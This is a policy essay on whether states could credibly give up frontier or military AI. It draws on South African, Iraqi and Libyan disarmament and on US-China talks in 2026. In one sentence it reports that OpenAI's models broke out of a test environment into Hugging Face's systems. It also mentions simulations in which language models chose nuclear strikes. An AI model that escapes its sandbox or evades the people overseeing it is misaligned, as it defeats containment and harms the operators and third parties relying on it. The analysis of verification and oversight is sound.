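Governments drew the opposite conclusion from Iraq's missing weapons. In December 2002 the Iraqi government gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, denying it had any banned weapons. The denial was essentially true. The American government called the declaration false, largely because it did not fill the gaps in the record left by Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991. Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during the South African inspections, now headed the search for chemical and biological weapons. Five weeks before the United States invaded, he warned the Security Council that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist.

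Iraq had done much to earn this distrust. Saddam Hussein was still in power, he had lied to inspectors for years, and no opposition inside the country could have contradicted him. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that he had also wanted Iran to think he might still have weapons of mass destruction, and some of his own generals were surprised to learn in late 2002 that he did not.

But the American government also had a reason not to accept good evidence. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and even a complete declaration would not have achieved that. A state that honestly gives up a capability may therefore get no reward if its rivals want something else. When foreign governments are eager for a success, as many were in Libya, the same bias helps a state that is lying.

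### Who could expose a false promise about AI

In a democracy, the closest equivalent to the ANC for AI is the next government. A new American president gains access to classified programmes and might want to reveal that a predecessor broke a promise. But presidents of both parties have kept inherited intelligence programmes secret, and a covert AI project that gave the country a lead would be tempting to keep. A new president can also cancel the promise, as Donald Trump did in 2018 when he withdrew from the nuclear agreement his predecessor had made with Iran.

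China has no opposition party that expects to govern. A Chinese renunciation would therefore need more thorough inspection to be as believable as South Africa's, and Chinese officials could reasonably object that this holds them to a higher standard because of their political system.

Rival companies might be more useful than rival politicians. If the American government ordered all its AI companies to stop frontier training, each would lose money if a competitor carried on in secret. They would also be well placed to notice, because they buy from the same chip suppliers, rent from the same data centre owners and recruit the same researchers. For example, a company would be suspicious if an unknown contractor suddenly hired 20 of its specialists in large training runs.

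This would work best against a company that was deceiving its own government. If the government ran the covert project itself, it could pay the other companies for their losses or bring them in under secrecy rules. A rival's complaint would also need checking, since a company could make an accusation simply to get inspectors into a competitor's offices.

### The United States and China in 2026

Any serious promise to stop frontier development would have to convince the United States, China or both, and in 2026 neither was inclined to trust the other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless. Four days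 later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay that called for a safety slowdown but also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world.

The American government's motive also differs from de Klerk's, because he gave up a weapon he no longer needed and it wants to keep its lead in AI. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason China wanted to talk, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

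The strongest pressure for a way to slow down came from inside the industry, in the employees' statement of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

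The signatories wanted tools for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In the passage that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement shows that many insiders would welcome verification, and they would be valuable witnesses if their employers ever made a promise. It is weak evidence that the employers would keep one, because the companies gave up nothing when their employees signed.

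China and the United States made modest progress in September. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

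An incident channel lets one government warn the other but doesn't let either check anything, which is part of its appeal. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires no prior trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. However, such channels have a poor record. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or which incidents they would have to report, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China called the talks a dialogue on AI, while the White House called them a dialogue on "super intelligence".

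Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

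Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), whose 12 authors are Chinese and Western. They discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another country can check, and divide the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The first would include inspections of a laboratory, the second repeating parts of a training run, and the third chips that report their location. They want the two countries to develop the methods in a way that both trust, and acknowledge that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

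This joint work could partly substitute for the political change that made South Africa's claim believable, because an inspector who already trusts the tools has less need to trust the government. But Shih and colleagues consider commitments that both countries share, where each would accept inspection in order to inspect the other. A state that gave up frontier AI alone could not offer that bargain.

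### What the companies stand to lose

South Africa's nuclear weapons programme had no customers, and its employees worked for the state. At the end, it employed 300 people and cost 20 to 25 million rand (6 to 7 million dollars) a year to run. De Klerk could close it without telling most of his government or causing losses to shareholders.

A president who ended frontier AI development would face a very different economy. Roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and about a third of Americans' wealth is in shares. Pension funds, chip makers and power companies would all lobby for exceptions, and each exception would make a covert programme easier to hide. Other governments would have to ask whether the promise was true today and whether it could survive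 the next recession.

The prisoner's dilemma in that title is a standard problem in game theory, in which two parties would both be better off cooperating but each gains by defecting. The illustrative scores below show how well two companies do, with company A's score first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by continuing, and the same is true of B. So both continue and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3. An unverified promise doesn't change this, because A can make the promise and continue anyway.

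Verification helps by making secret work risky. Suppose two companies promise to slow down, and inspectors would catch a cheat with probability p, in time for the other company to start again. Cheating yields 4 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails, or 4 − 2p on average. Keeping the promise yields 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is above 50 percent. If secret work could win a lasting lead worth 10 points instead of 4, the average becomes 10 − 8p, and inspectors would need to catch more than 87.5 percent of cheats. The same reasoning applies to two countries. The more decisive governments believe an AI lead would be, the better inspections have to be before either will trust the other. AI companies raise that requirement when they make public claims about what their next models will do.

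Modest verification was enough in South Africa because de Klerk's government had little reason to cheat. Secretly keeping a bomb would have gained it very little in 1993, and if the bomb had been discovered, the government would have lost sanctions relief and much of its credibility in the negotiations.

### Whether a costly act could replace a change of government

A state that can't point to a change of government could try to prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice. This works if the loss is smaller than B, the benefit of being believed, for an honest state and larger than B for one that plans to cheat. A sacrifice that is equally large for both doesn't show which one is honest.

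People usually find an embarrassing admission more credible than a flattering one, and De Klerk's speech was embarrassing in some ways. He admitted that his government had kept a nuclear arsenal secret, which gave the ANC material to attack him with. But Gaddafi also made a startling admission in 2003, which included chemical weapons, and he still kept his mustard shells, so a state can admit to a lot in order to protect what it keeps hidden.

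For AI, the obvious sacrifice is hardware. A country with only 84,000 H100s, which would have cost about 2.6 billion dollars at 2025 prices and could match the largest training runs of that year in 90 days, could hand them all to foreign custodians. It could then no longer carry out such a run at home, so the gesture would be convincing unless it had undeclared chips or rented some abroad. If the United States gave up the same number, it would prove almost nothing, because OpenAI alone was using about 20 times as many at the end of 2025. To be convincing, a leading country would have to surrender most of its chips, and its hospitals and businesses would lose the use of finished models. That loss would hurt an honest government almost as much as a dishonest one.

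Removing the fast network links between servers would better distinguish a government that had given up frontier training from one planning a secret run. A large pretraining run depends on those links, but a few servers can answer a user's question without them. A government that had given up frontier training would therefore lose little by taking out the links and locking them up under foreign seal, while one planning a secret run could no longer use its declared data centres for it. The test is imperfect because technicians could refit the equipment within weeks if the state broke the seals, and developers can spread some later stages of training over loosely connected chips. Removing the links would hardly affect military AI, since a targeting model can fit on a single server.

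A democracy could also recreate part of the ANC's role by law. It could give a parliamentary committee with opposition members the right to enter any government AI facility, and put engineers from competing companies on the committee's staff. The committee would work only if its members could publish a suspected breach without the government's permission, which existing intelligence committees generally can't do. In a one-party state, foreign inspectors living there permanently would have to do this job, and the government could expel them.

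## Military AI programmes

Frontier AI development needs large data centres, which inspectors have some chance of finding. But a state that promised to end military AI would keep its drones, headquarters and most of its computers, and change only the software on them. Inspectors would have to look for that change in the places armed forces guard most closely.

### Software inside ordinary weapons

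Inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in South Africa, but a targeting model leaves no comparable trace on the chips that run it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that inspectors at a data centre would likewise find no physical difference between permitted and forbidden computations. It calls for technology that monitors computations as they happen and ideally blocks the forbidden ones.

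Older arms treaties covered weapons that inspectors could measure. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no comparable test that could reveal a dangerous system before it does harm.

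A drone that recognises tanks can look exactly like one that doesn't, because both need a camera, a radio and a processor for navigation and video. A command system shows the same map whether or not software has ranked the targets on it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which builds on Coe and Vaynman's work, argues that arms treaties are most likely to succeed when a technology is easy to distinguish and separate from civilian uses, and that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. South Africa's bombs were easy to distinguish and separate from civilian technology, because a gun barrel that fires uranium has no other use.

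Even if inspectors watched technicians delete a targeting model, an update could restore it. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the software update problem in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study led from the University of Oxford. A model with 10 million weights takes up about 10 megabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second link could send to a drone in eight seconds. By contrast, South Africa would have needed weeks or months to make new uranium cores for its empty bombs.

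A model that small can run on the drone itself, so the army doesn't need a data centre to use it. Training it also takes little computation. Suppose it needs 10 billion operations to examine one image, training takes three times as many per image, and the developer runs 100,000 images through it 300 times. The total is 9 × 10^17 operations, roughly a millionth of the amount above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. One H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would finish in about 38 minutes, and a good gaming computer could do it overnight.

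### Claude in the Maven system

Other military AI systems are large, but armed forces can get them from civilian companies. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on it until staff protests led the company to let the contract lapse. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, later built the Maven system that now helps officers find and choose targets. In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

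At the time, Maven reportedly ran Claude, an Anthropic AI model that office workers also use to write code and summarise documents. In June, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

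Amodei's uncertainty is a serious problem for an inspector. A state could close every military AI project and still buy a general-purpose model, and the records of how officers used it might exist only on classified networks. The inspector would then learn little from the supplier beyond the contract.

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a California court had found a parallel one unconstitutional in August. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's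 argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A government that objects to a domestic supplier's influence over AI models would probably object far more to foreign inspectors.

### What the Oxford study found

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify several kinds of AI agreement, both today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on what data centres compute, the rating rises from "no" to "yes". For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it rises only from "very limited" to "limited", which they attribute to technical limits combined with the need to keep weapons secret. They deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms, so the data centre rating is probably not too optimistic.

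They discuss four things a state could try to prove about a weapon with AI on board.

| What the state would prove | How it could do so | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing | A neutral party examines the design and the devices | The inspection exposes unrelated secrets, and a remote computer could give the order to fire |
| The device is too weak for full autonomy | Inspectors check its processor, memory, internal connections or power supply | Better algorithms let weaker hardware do more |
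| The installed model is the approved one | The device reports a digest of the model, or its chips run only licensed models | The hardware is speculative, and the strictest version would prevent software updates |
| The device follows rules in use | Its chip checks each action and shuts down after a violation | The checks use scarce computing power, and the owner could study them to find a way round |

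Limiting the hardware seems the most practical of these, because replacing the processors in thousands of drones takes longer than sending them new software. But it would work only against systems that need a lot of computing power, so it wouldn't stop drones from recognising vehicles.

The last two methods need chips that enforce rules even against their owner. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building such chips into military systems, where they could enforce a promise about future behaviour. It leaves open how other states could check that engineers had fitted the chips correctly without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

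Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI researchers should take a leading role in developing the missing tools, because arms control experts can't develop them alone. They compare AI with biological weapons, where negotiators have failed for decades to agree on inspections. Like AI, biology involves many private companies, research skills that have spread around the world, and methods with mostly peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

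One of their proposals is to limit compute for military AI only. They suggest that compute may track danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. The suggestion is plausible for large models that advise commanders, but it looks wrong for the models in drones, where 38 minutes of training on one chip may be enough.

How much these methods could achieve depends on what exactly a state promises. Four possible promises differ a great deal in this respect.

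### No AI in nuclear launch decisions

This promise concerns a few command posts and communication links. An inspector could read the launch procedures, watch a drill, and check that several people have to turn keys or enter codes before an order goes out. A state might also show that the equipment carrying the order has no processor that can run an AI model, which would be easiest for old systems.

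An inspector would not see what had persuaded leaders to order a launch. In September 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused Soviet satellites to signal that five American missiles were incoming, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had processed the warning and presented it to him as a confident assessment, he might have passed it on, and humans would still have made the launch decision. Fujimoto and Benz note that the American plan to link sensors and commanders, which uses AI to help interpret information, extends to nuclear command and control.

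AI advice could be dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models from 2025 and earlier played national decision-makers, and some chose nuclear strikes. Fujimoto and Benz know of no way to verify that an advanced model wouldn't do the same in a real system. An inspector would need access to a state's warning and advisory systems to know whether they contained such a model. No nuclear power is likely to let a rival study these systems, because the rival might learn how to disable them.

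Modest evidence might be enough, because most governments have little to gain from letting software launch their weapons. The main exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation, though by most accounts a few officers still had to act before it could launch missiles.

### No weapon that attacks people without human approval

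Inspectors could examine a drone's firing circuit to see whether it needs a signal from an operator. At a test range, they could cut the radio link and see whether the drone still attacked a dummy target. They could also read the logs of past strikes to see who approved each one and when. In wartime the enemy would capture wrecked drones. Harack and colleagues suggest that a suitable chip could let an examiner identify the model from the wreckage.

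A successful test would show only how one drone behaved with the software it had that day. Armies have a strong reason to load different software in a war, because a drone that can finish an attack alone remains useful when jamming cuts its radio link. A state could also say that its drones attack only vehicles, even though vehicles usually have people in them.

Logs would record that a human approved a target whether or not the officer had seriously considered it. A single officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, about as many as Maven helped strike, would have 86 seconds for each and would probably just accept the software's choice. Ten officers working in parallel around the clock would each have about 14 minutes per target, which might be enough to question that choice.

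### No AI targeting system in service

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that armies gain more from building a technology into their training, doctrine and routines than from inventing it. Those routines leave evidence that helps inspectors. A targeting system in regular use needs contracts, user accounts, manuals, courses and exercises. An inspector could read the records of these, examine the software at a few headquarters, and ask officers how they chose targets before and after the system was shut down.

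A military AI system also needs many users. If 2,000 officers used a forbidden system and each had a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 86 percent. The real chance might be much lower, since Circle's staff kept South Africa's secret for years. However, Circle never had more than a few hundred people.

If the armed forces used AI models in data centres, inspectors could sample that use. Harack and colleagues propose that the operator commit to a digest of every exchange with a model before inspectors choose which to check. A mutually trusted facility would then run the checks, perhaps after an agreed delay to protect current operations. If one exchange in 1,000 broke the rules, 3,000 random samples would include at least one violation about 95 percent of the time. Harack and colleagues think the system could hide everything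 else about the military's work, even the location of its computers.

As with training runs, the sample would not show what an exchange was for. It would also not cover small models on laptops, or a targeting function that a supplier had moved into ordinary mapping software.

### No dedicated military AI laboratory

Closing a laboratory produces the kind of evidence South Africa could offer. Inspectors could visit the empty building, check that its budget and payroll had ended, and interview former staff about where they went. They could return without warning to see whether anyone had moved back in.

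But the promise would restrict very little. The same researchers could continue their work at a defence contractor, a university or an intelligence agency, and the armed forces could buy a model from a civilian company. The word "dedicated" weakens the promise further, because a laboratory that spent a tenth of its time on commercial projects might no longer count. This is the easiest of the four promises to check, and a state planning to cheat would probably offer it first.

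### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

Governments have so far moved only towards the nuclear and human-approval promises. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent described their agreement on television. According to Reuters, he said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

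The differences between these versions would matter to an inspector. The first covers every decision, down to a single drone strike, while the other two cover only major actions, a term Bessent did not define. A drone that hunted soldiers on its own would violate the first version but perhaps not the others. "Involved" could also mean either approving each target or switching the system on.

China's account is narrower still on this point. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it does not mention military decisions. Neither account describes any way to check compliance. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the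 agreement would work.

The two countries had been more precise about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the affirmation the first such statement by the two countries (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement had no verification method either, and Perry World House noted in November 2026 that governments had still made no formal commitment to keep AI out of launch decisions.

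The 2026 agreement covers much more than the 2024 statement, but its text is weaker evidence of what China accepted. For others to be able to check it, the two governments would have to publish the same wording and say which actions count as major. They could then exchange their rules on human approval and invite observers to exercises. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures of this kind, which rely on openness rather than agreed limits, because they think it may be too early for arms control on AI. Harack and colleagues describe current practice as far from this, with states mostly applying their own reading of the rules for AI weapons and outsiders seeing almost nothing of how they do it.

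### How South Africa dealt with its missiles

South Africa also had missile technology that no international body could inspect. In 1989 it launched a large rocket, by most accounts with Israeli help, in what it presented as a satellite launch programme. The IAEA had agreed to leave delivery systems out of its visits, and Kelley writes that the agency was not capable of verifying the destruction of actual weapons, even the bombs. American personnel destroyed much of the missile capability under an arrangement between the two governments. South Africa cancelled the programme in 1993, and in 1995 it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of such technology.

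This worked because large rockets depend on equipment that officials can find and destroy, and because the Americans knew what to look for and had little to learn from what they saw. It was only a partial answer because the engineers kept their knowledge, and other governments largely had to take the word of the two that were present.

A state could copy this arrangement for AI by scrapping a whole class of attack drones while officers from a rival country counted them. The state would also lose the ordinary uses of those drones, and its targeting model would still run on any other drone with a camera and a processor.

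## Keeping the capability from coming back

A state that scraps its nuclear weapons can later start building new ones. The IAEA therefore kept checking South Africa long after its favourable report of September 1993. According to the Belfer Center, the agency's work from 1993 included setting up early warning of any attempt by South Africa to rebuild its weapons programme.

### Seventeen years of checks

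Inspectors watched dual-use equipment, such as presses and milling machines that had made bomb parts but could also make car parts. Kelley writes that the machines gradually went to other industries, where they were clearly not serving a new weapons programme, and that the IAEA stopped the special monitoring in 2004. The safeguards agreement did not require the monitoring, and the agency had better uses for the staff. Kelley also thought South Africa was unlikely to make such primitive bombs again, but this reason is weak because a government in a hurry would want a simple bomb.

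Monitoring a list of old machines also left a gap. In the year the monitoring ended, police found the enrichment plant that Tradefin had built for Libya, in a factory that was not among the sites the IAEA revisited that year.

By then the agency had a more general power, because South Africa had adopted an additional protocol in September 2002. This voluntary supplement to its safeguards agreement lets the IAEA ask more questions and inspect suspicious sites. The IAEA still did not reach its broader conclusion until its statement for 2010. Kelley says the agency had officially confirmed by 1995 that the initial report was correct. Checking correctness therefore took about four years and checking completeness almost twenty, in a small country that cooperated. Measuring some of the HEU waste continued until 2012. Kelley expects the work to take decades in countries with larger nuclear industries.

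Iraq had much closer monitoring for a much shorter time. Between 1994 and 1998 the inspectors made about 1,500 visits and interviews there, mostly at ordinary factories, and recorded the serial numbers of machine tools across the country. Then Iraq expelled them. When they returned in 2002, they found that nothing significant had restarted. This is some evidence that a dismantled programme can stay dismantled without inspectors present, but Iraq was under sanctions and had lost most of its nuclear facilities.

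### The uranium South Africa kept

South Africa melted down the uranium from its bombs and cast it into ingots, which it stores in a former silver vault at Pelindaba. In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives* put the remaining stock at about 220 kilograms. That would be enough for four bombs of the old design, which used 55 kilograms each.

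All such figures are estimates, because South Africa keeps the amount secret. *South Africa's Nuclear Free Decade* (Cirincione, 2004) gave 330 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium and 55 kilograms enriched to 80 percent. These add up to the 385 kilograms that Albright estimates went into the seven bomb cores, so they are probably the amounts removed from the weapons rather than what was left after a decade of use.

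The NPT lets members own HEU as long as it is under safeguards. Kelley points out that pressure from other governments, not an IAEA rule, decides who has to give it up. Libya had to give up even a single cylinder of uranium gas. South Africa had dismantled its bombs without being forced to, then admitted to them without any legal duty to do so, and most governments trusted it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019) also says South Africa's stock is under 24-hour IAEA surveillance, so a government that took uranium out to make a bomb would probably be detected at the start.

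The United States was less satisfied, mainly because it feared theft. In November 2007 two groups of armed men broke into Pelindaba. One group reached the emergency control centre and shot an employee before fleeing. American officials believed the raiders wanted the uranium, while the South African government called it an ordinary burglary. Nobody was charged. An IAEA security team reportedly found no evidence of a threat to the sensitive areas.

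In August 2011 President Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma offering American help to turn the HEU into reactor fuel. Zuma refused. In 2013 Obama asked for a different stock, the HEU in old reactor fuel, and offered about 350 kilograms of fresh low-enriched fuel worth 5 million dollars in return. Zuma never accepted that offer either.

South African officials gave several reasons for keeping the uranium. It had earned money as a raw material for medical isotopes, and someone might find a new use for it. Some officials also thought the American requests implied that Africans could not be trusted with nuclear material. Minty, who was the country's main nuclear diplomat for years, objected that the nuclear powers were keeping their own weapons. "People who smoke can't tell someone else not to smoke," he told the Center for Public Integrity.

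The commercial reason for keeping the stock has since become much weaker. South Africa was using only about 7.5 kilograms a year for isotopes, a rate at which 220 kilograms would last 29 years, and it finished switching isotope production to low-enriched uranium in 2017. The remaining reasons are mostly bargaining power and national pride. Other governments' acceptance of the stock seems reasonable if the concern is rearmament, but it is harder to justify if the concern is theft, because preventing theft depends on guards and fences rather than inspectors.

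### A decision each government renews

In *Staying the course*, the political scientist Joelien Pretorius (2024) describes South African disarmament as a choice that later governments have had to keep making. Each has weighed the benefits and drawbacks of staying disarmed, along with its sense of what a responsible state should do. These considerations have settled into an equilibrium in which no government has had much reason to change course.

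That equilibrium depends on a narrow definition of "irreversible". According to Pretorius, South African policymakers take it to mean moving the uranium out of military use and putting it under safeguards, but not surrendering the uranium or the right to enrich more. She thinks South Africa would go that far only as part of a wider move towards disarmament by the states that still have nuclear weapons.

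South Africa is now using the right it kept to enrich uranium. World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026) reports that the state nuclear company, Necsa, and an American-owned firm, Quantum Leap Energy, have agreed to build an enrichment plant at Pelindaba. Quantum Leap's parent company traces its origins to the South African enrichment programme of the 1980s. The plant would make fuel for advanced reactors, containing 5 to 20 percent U-235. The energy ministry approved the necessary materials and equipment in July, and the partners are refurbishing an old test facility.

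This is legal, and the fuel would be below the HEU threshold. But 20 percent is much closer to weapon grade than it sounds. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235, and at 20 percent only four are left. If the tails contain 0.3 percent U-235, enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the separative work needed to enrich it to 90 percent. About 250 kilograms of the 20 percent material, enriched further, would be enough for one 55-kilogram core. The new plant hardly changes how quickly South Africa could rearm while it has weapon-grade uranium in its vault, but it would matter a great deal if South Africa ever gave up that uranium.

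Other governments have reversed such choices. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many governments still don't recognise that withdrawal, but North Korea still has its bombs.

### Libya after the sanctions

Libya cooperated because Muammar Gaddafi's government wanted an end to sanctions and a return to the oil market. Kelley writes that the government saw little reason to be open once it had both. South Africa's leaders thought disarmament served their own country, so they kept cooperating after they had received the rewards.

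Libya's loss of interest did less damage than it might have because the United States had already removed the centrifuges, the machine tools for making more of them, and the uranium gas. Russia took back the research reactor's fuel. A later government that wanted to restart the program would have had to begin almost from nothing.

Libya kept an important capability in its missile factories, which had vacuum induction furnaces that can melt uranium in the quantities a bomb needs. The IAEA briefly put the factories on its inspection list, then took them off because they did not handle nuclear material. Kelley thinks this was a mistake. The agency had easy access to the furnaces at the time, and it is hard for inspectors to recover a right they have given up.

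Libya also affected what other governments expect from disarmament. Rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of Western air power, and many commentators concluded that he should have kept his nuclear programme. Kelley objects that Gaddafi had no real weapons programme, only drawings and no system for using them. Kelley is right about the facts, but a government deciding whether to renew its own promise may still agree with the commentators.

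### How long a state would need to rebuild

No check can guarantee what a future government will want. Verification can, however, make a change of mind slow and visible, which is why reconstitution time matters. It depends on four things: material, equipment, designs and skilled people. A state can look for all four at once, so the slowest sets the pace:

R = max(M, E, D, S) + A

M, E, D and S are the times needed to obtain the material, the equipment, the designs and the staff. A is the time needed to turn them into a working weapon or model, and R is the total. Under this formula, destroying the drawings adds nothing to R if the state would need longer to obtain uranium than to replace the drawings.

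The table applies the list to South Africa at the end of 1993 and to a state that has stopped frontier AI development but kept its chips, staff and old models.

| | South Africa, end of 1993 | State that has stopped frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | HEU metal for about seven bombs, in a monitored vault | Chips already running, and training data in storage |
| Equipment | Uranium workshop stripped, but ordinary machine tools available | Buildings, power supply and fast networks in place |
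| Designs | Most drawings shredded, but a simple design that engineers remembered | Code and old weights |
| People | About 300 former staff, beginning to scatter | Researchers still employed, many on permitted AI work |
| Final step | Cast the cores, make the barrels, assemble | Carry out a training run |
| Rough total | Months for a crude device, probably years for a reliable weapon | Weeks to improve an old model, three to four months for a new one |

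The South African estimate is based on the programme's history. The Y-Plant had produced enough HEU for one bomb by the second half of 1979, and the Atomic Energy Board assembled its first device that November. Producing the uranium had been the bottleneck, and South Africa still had it in storage in 1993. A weapon that an aircraft could carry safely took much longer, because Armscor spent years redesigning the safety mechanism. Shipping the HEU abroad would have delayed rebuilding a weapon more than any other measure, since South Africa would have needed to build a new plant or restart an old one to make more.

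### Why an AI programme could restart in months

In the AI column, the state already has every ingredient, so R is hardly longer than the training run. A state with 84,000 H100s could match the largest runs of 2025 in 90 days, plus perhaps a few weeks to move customers' work off the chips and test the system. Improving an existing model could take only weeks, because the state could skip pretraining.

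This is the time the state would need to regain its old position. Catching up with rivals that had continued development would take longer, and the gap would grow with each year the state abstained. The gap would be smaller if the state's researchers had kept working on methods.

Once other governments notice a restart, they have only the rest of R to respond. Suppose inspectors visit once a month, as they did in South Africa in 1991, and discover a restart on day 30 of a 90-day run. Other governments then have 60 days. If they had also stopped but kept their chips, they could begin their own runs and finish about a month after the state that cheated. A short reconstitution time is therefore less alarming when everyone has it, although a month might still matter if the new model could speed up research on the next one. If only one state had stopped, its rivals would be well ahead and have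 little to fear from its restart.

### Models anyone can download

Even a state that had handed over its chips and dismissed its staff could quickly regain much of what it gave up, because other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these trail the best models by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests.

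On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

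Other estimates of the gap are similar. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap of six to seven months for hacking skills. All these comparisons start from the release of a closed model, and Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good models privately before then.

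This limits how much AI capability any state can give up. A state could delete all its models, keep its promise for two years, then change its mind and that same day download a model only a few months behind the public frontier and run it on a dozen or so H100s. Each new release would also increase the capability within its reach, even if it did nothing. South Africa would have been in a similar position if other countries had been giving away enriched uranium.

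The floor has limits. A state that can run an open model can't necessarily build the next one, and Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full recipe for the training data. The floor also depends on which country stops. If China gave up frontier AI and its companies stopped publishing, the best new open models would come from developers that are now about three months further behind. A government could also ban the release of weights, which Washington debated and rejected in 2026, but a ban would not recall models already published.

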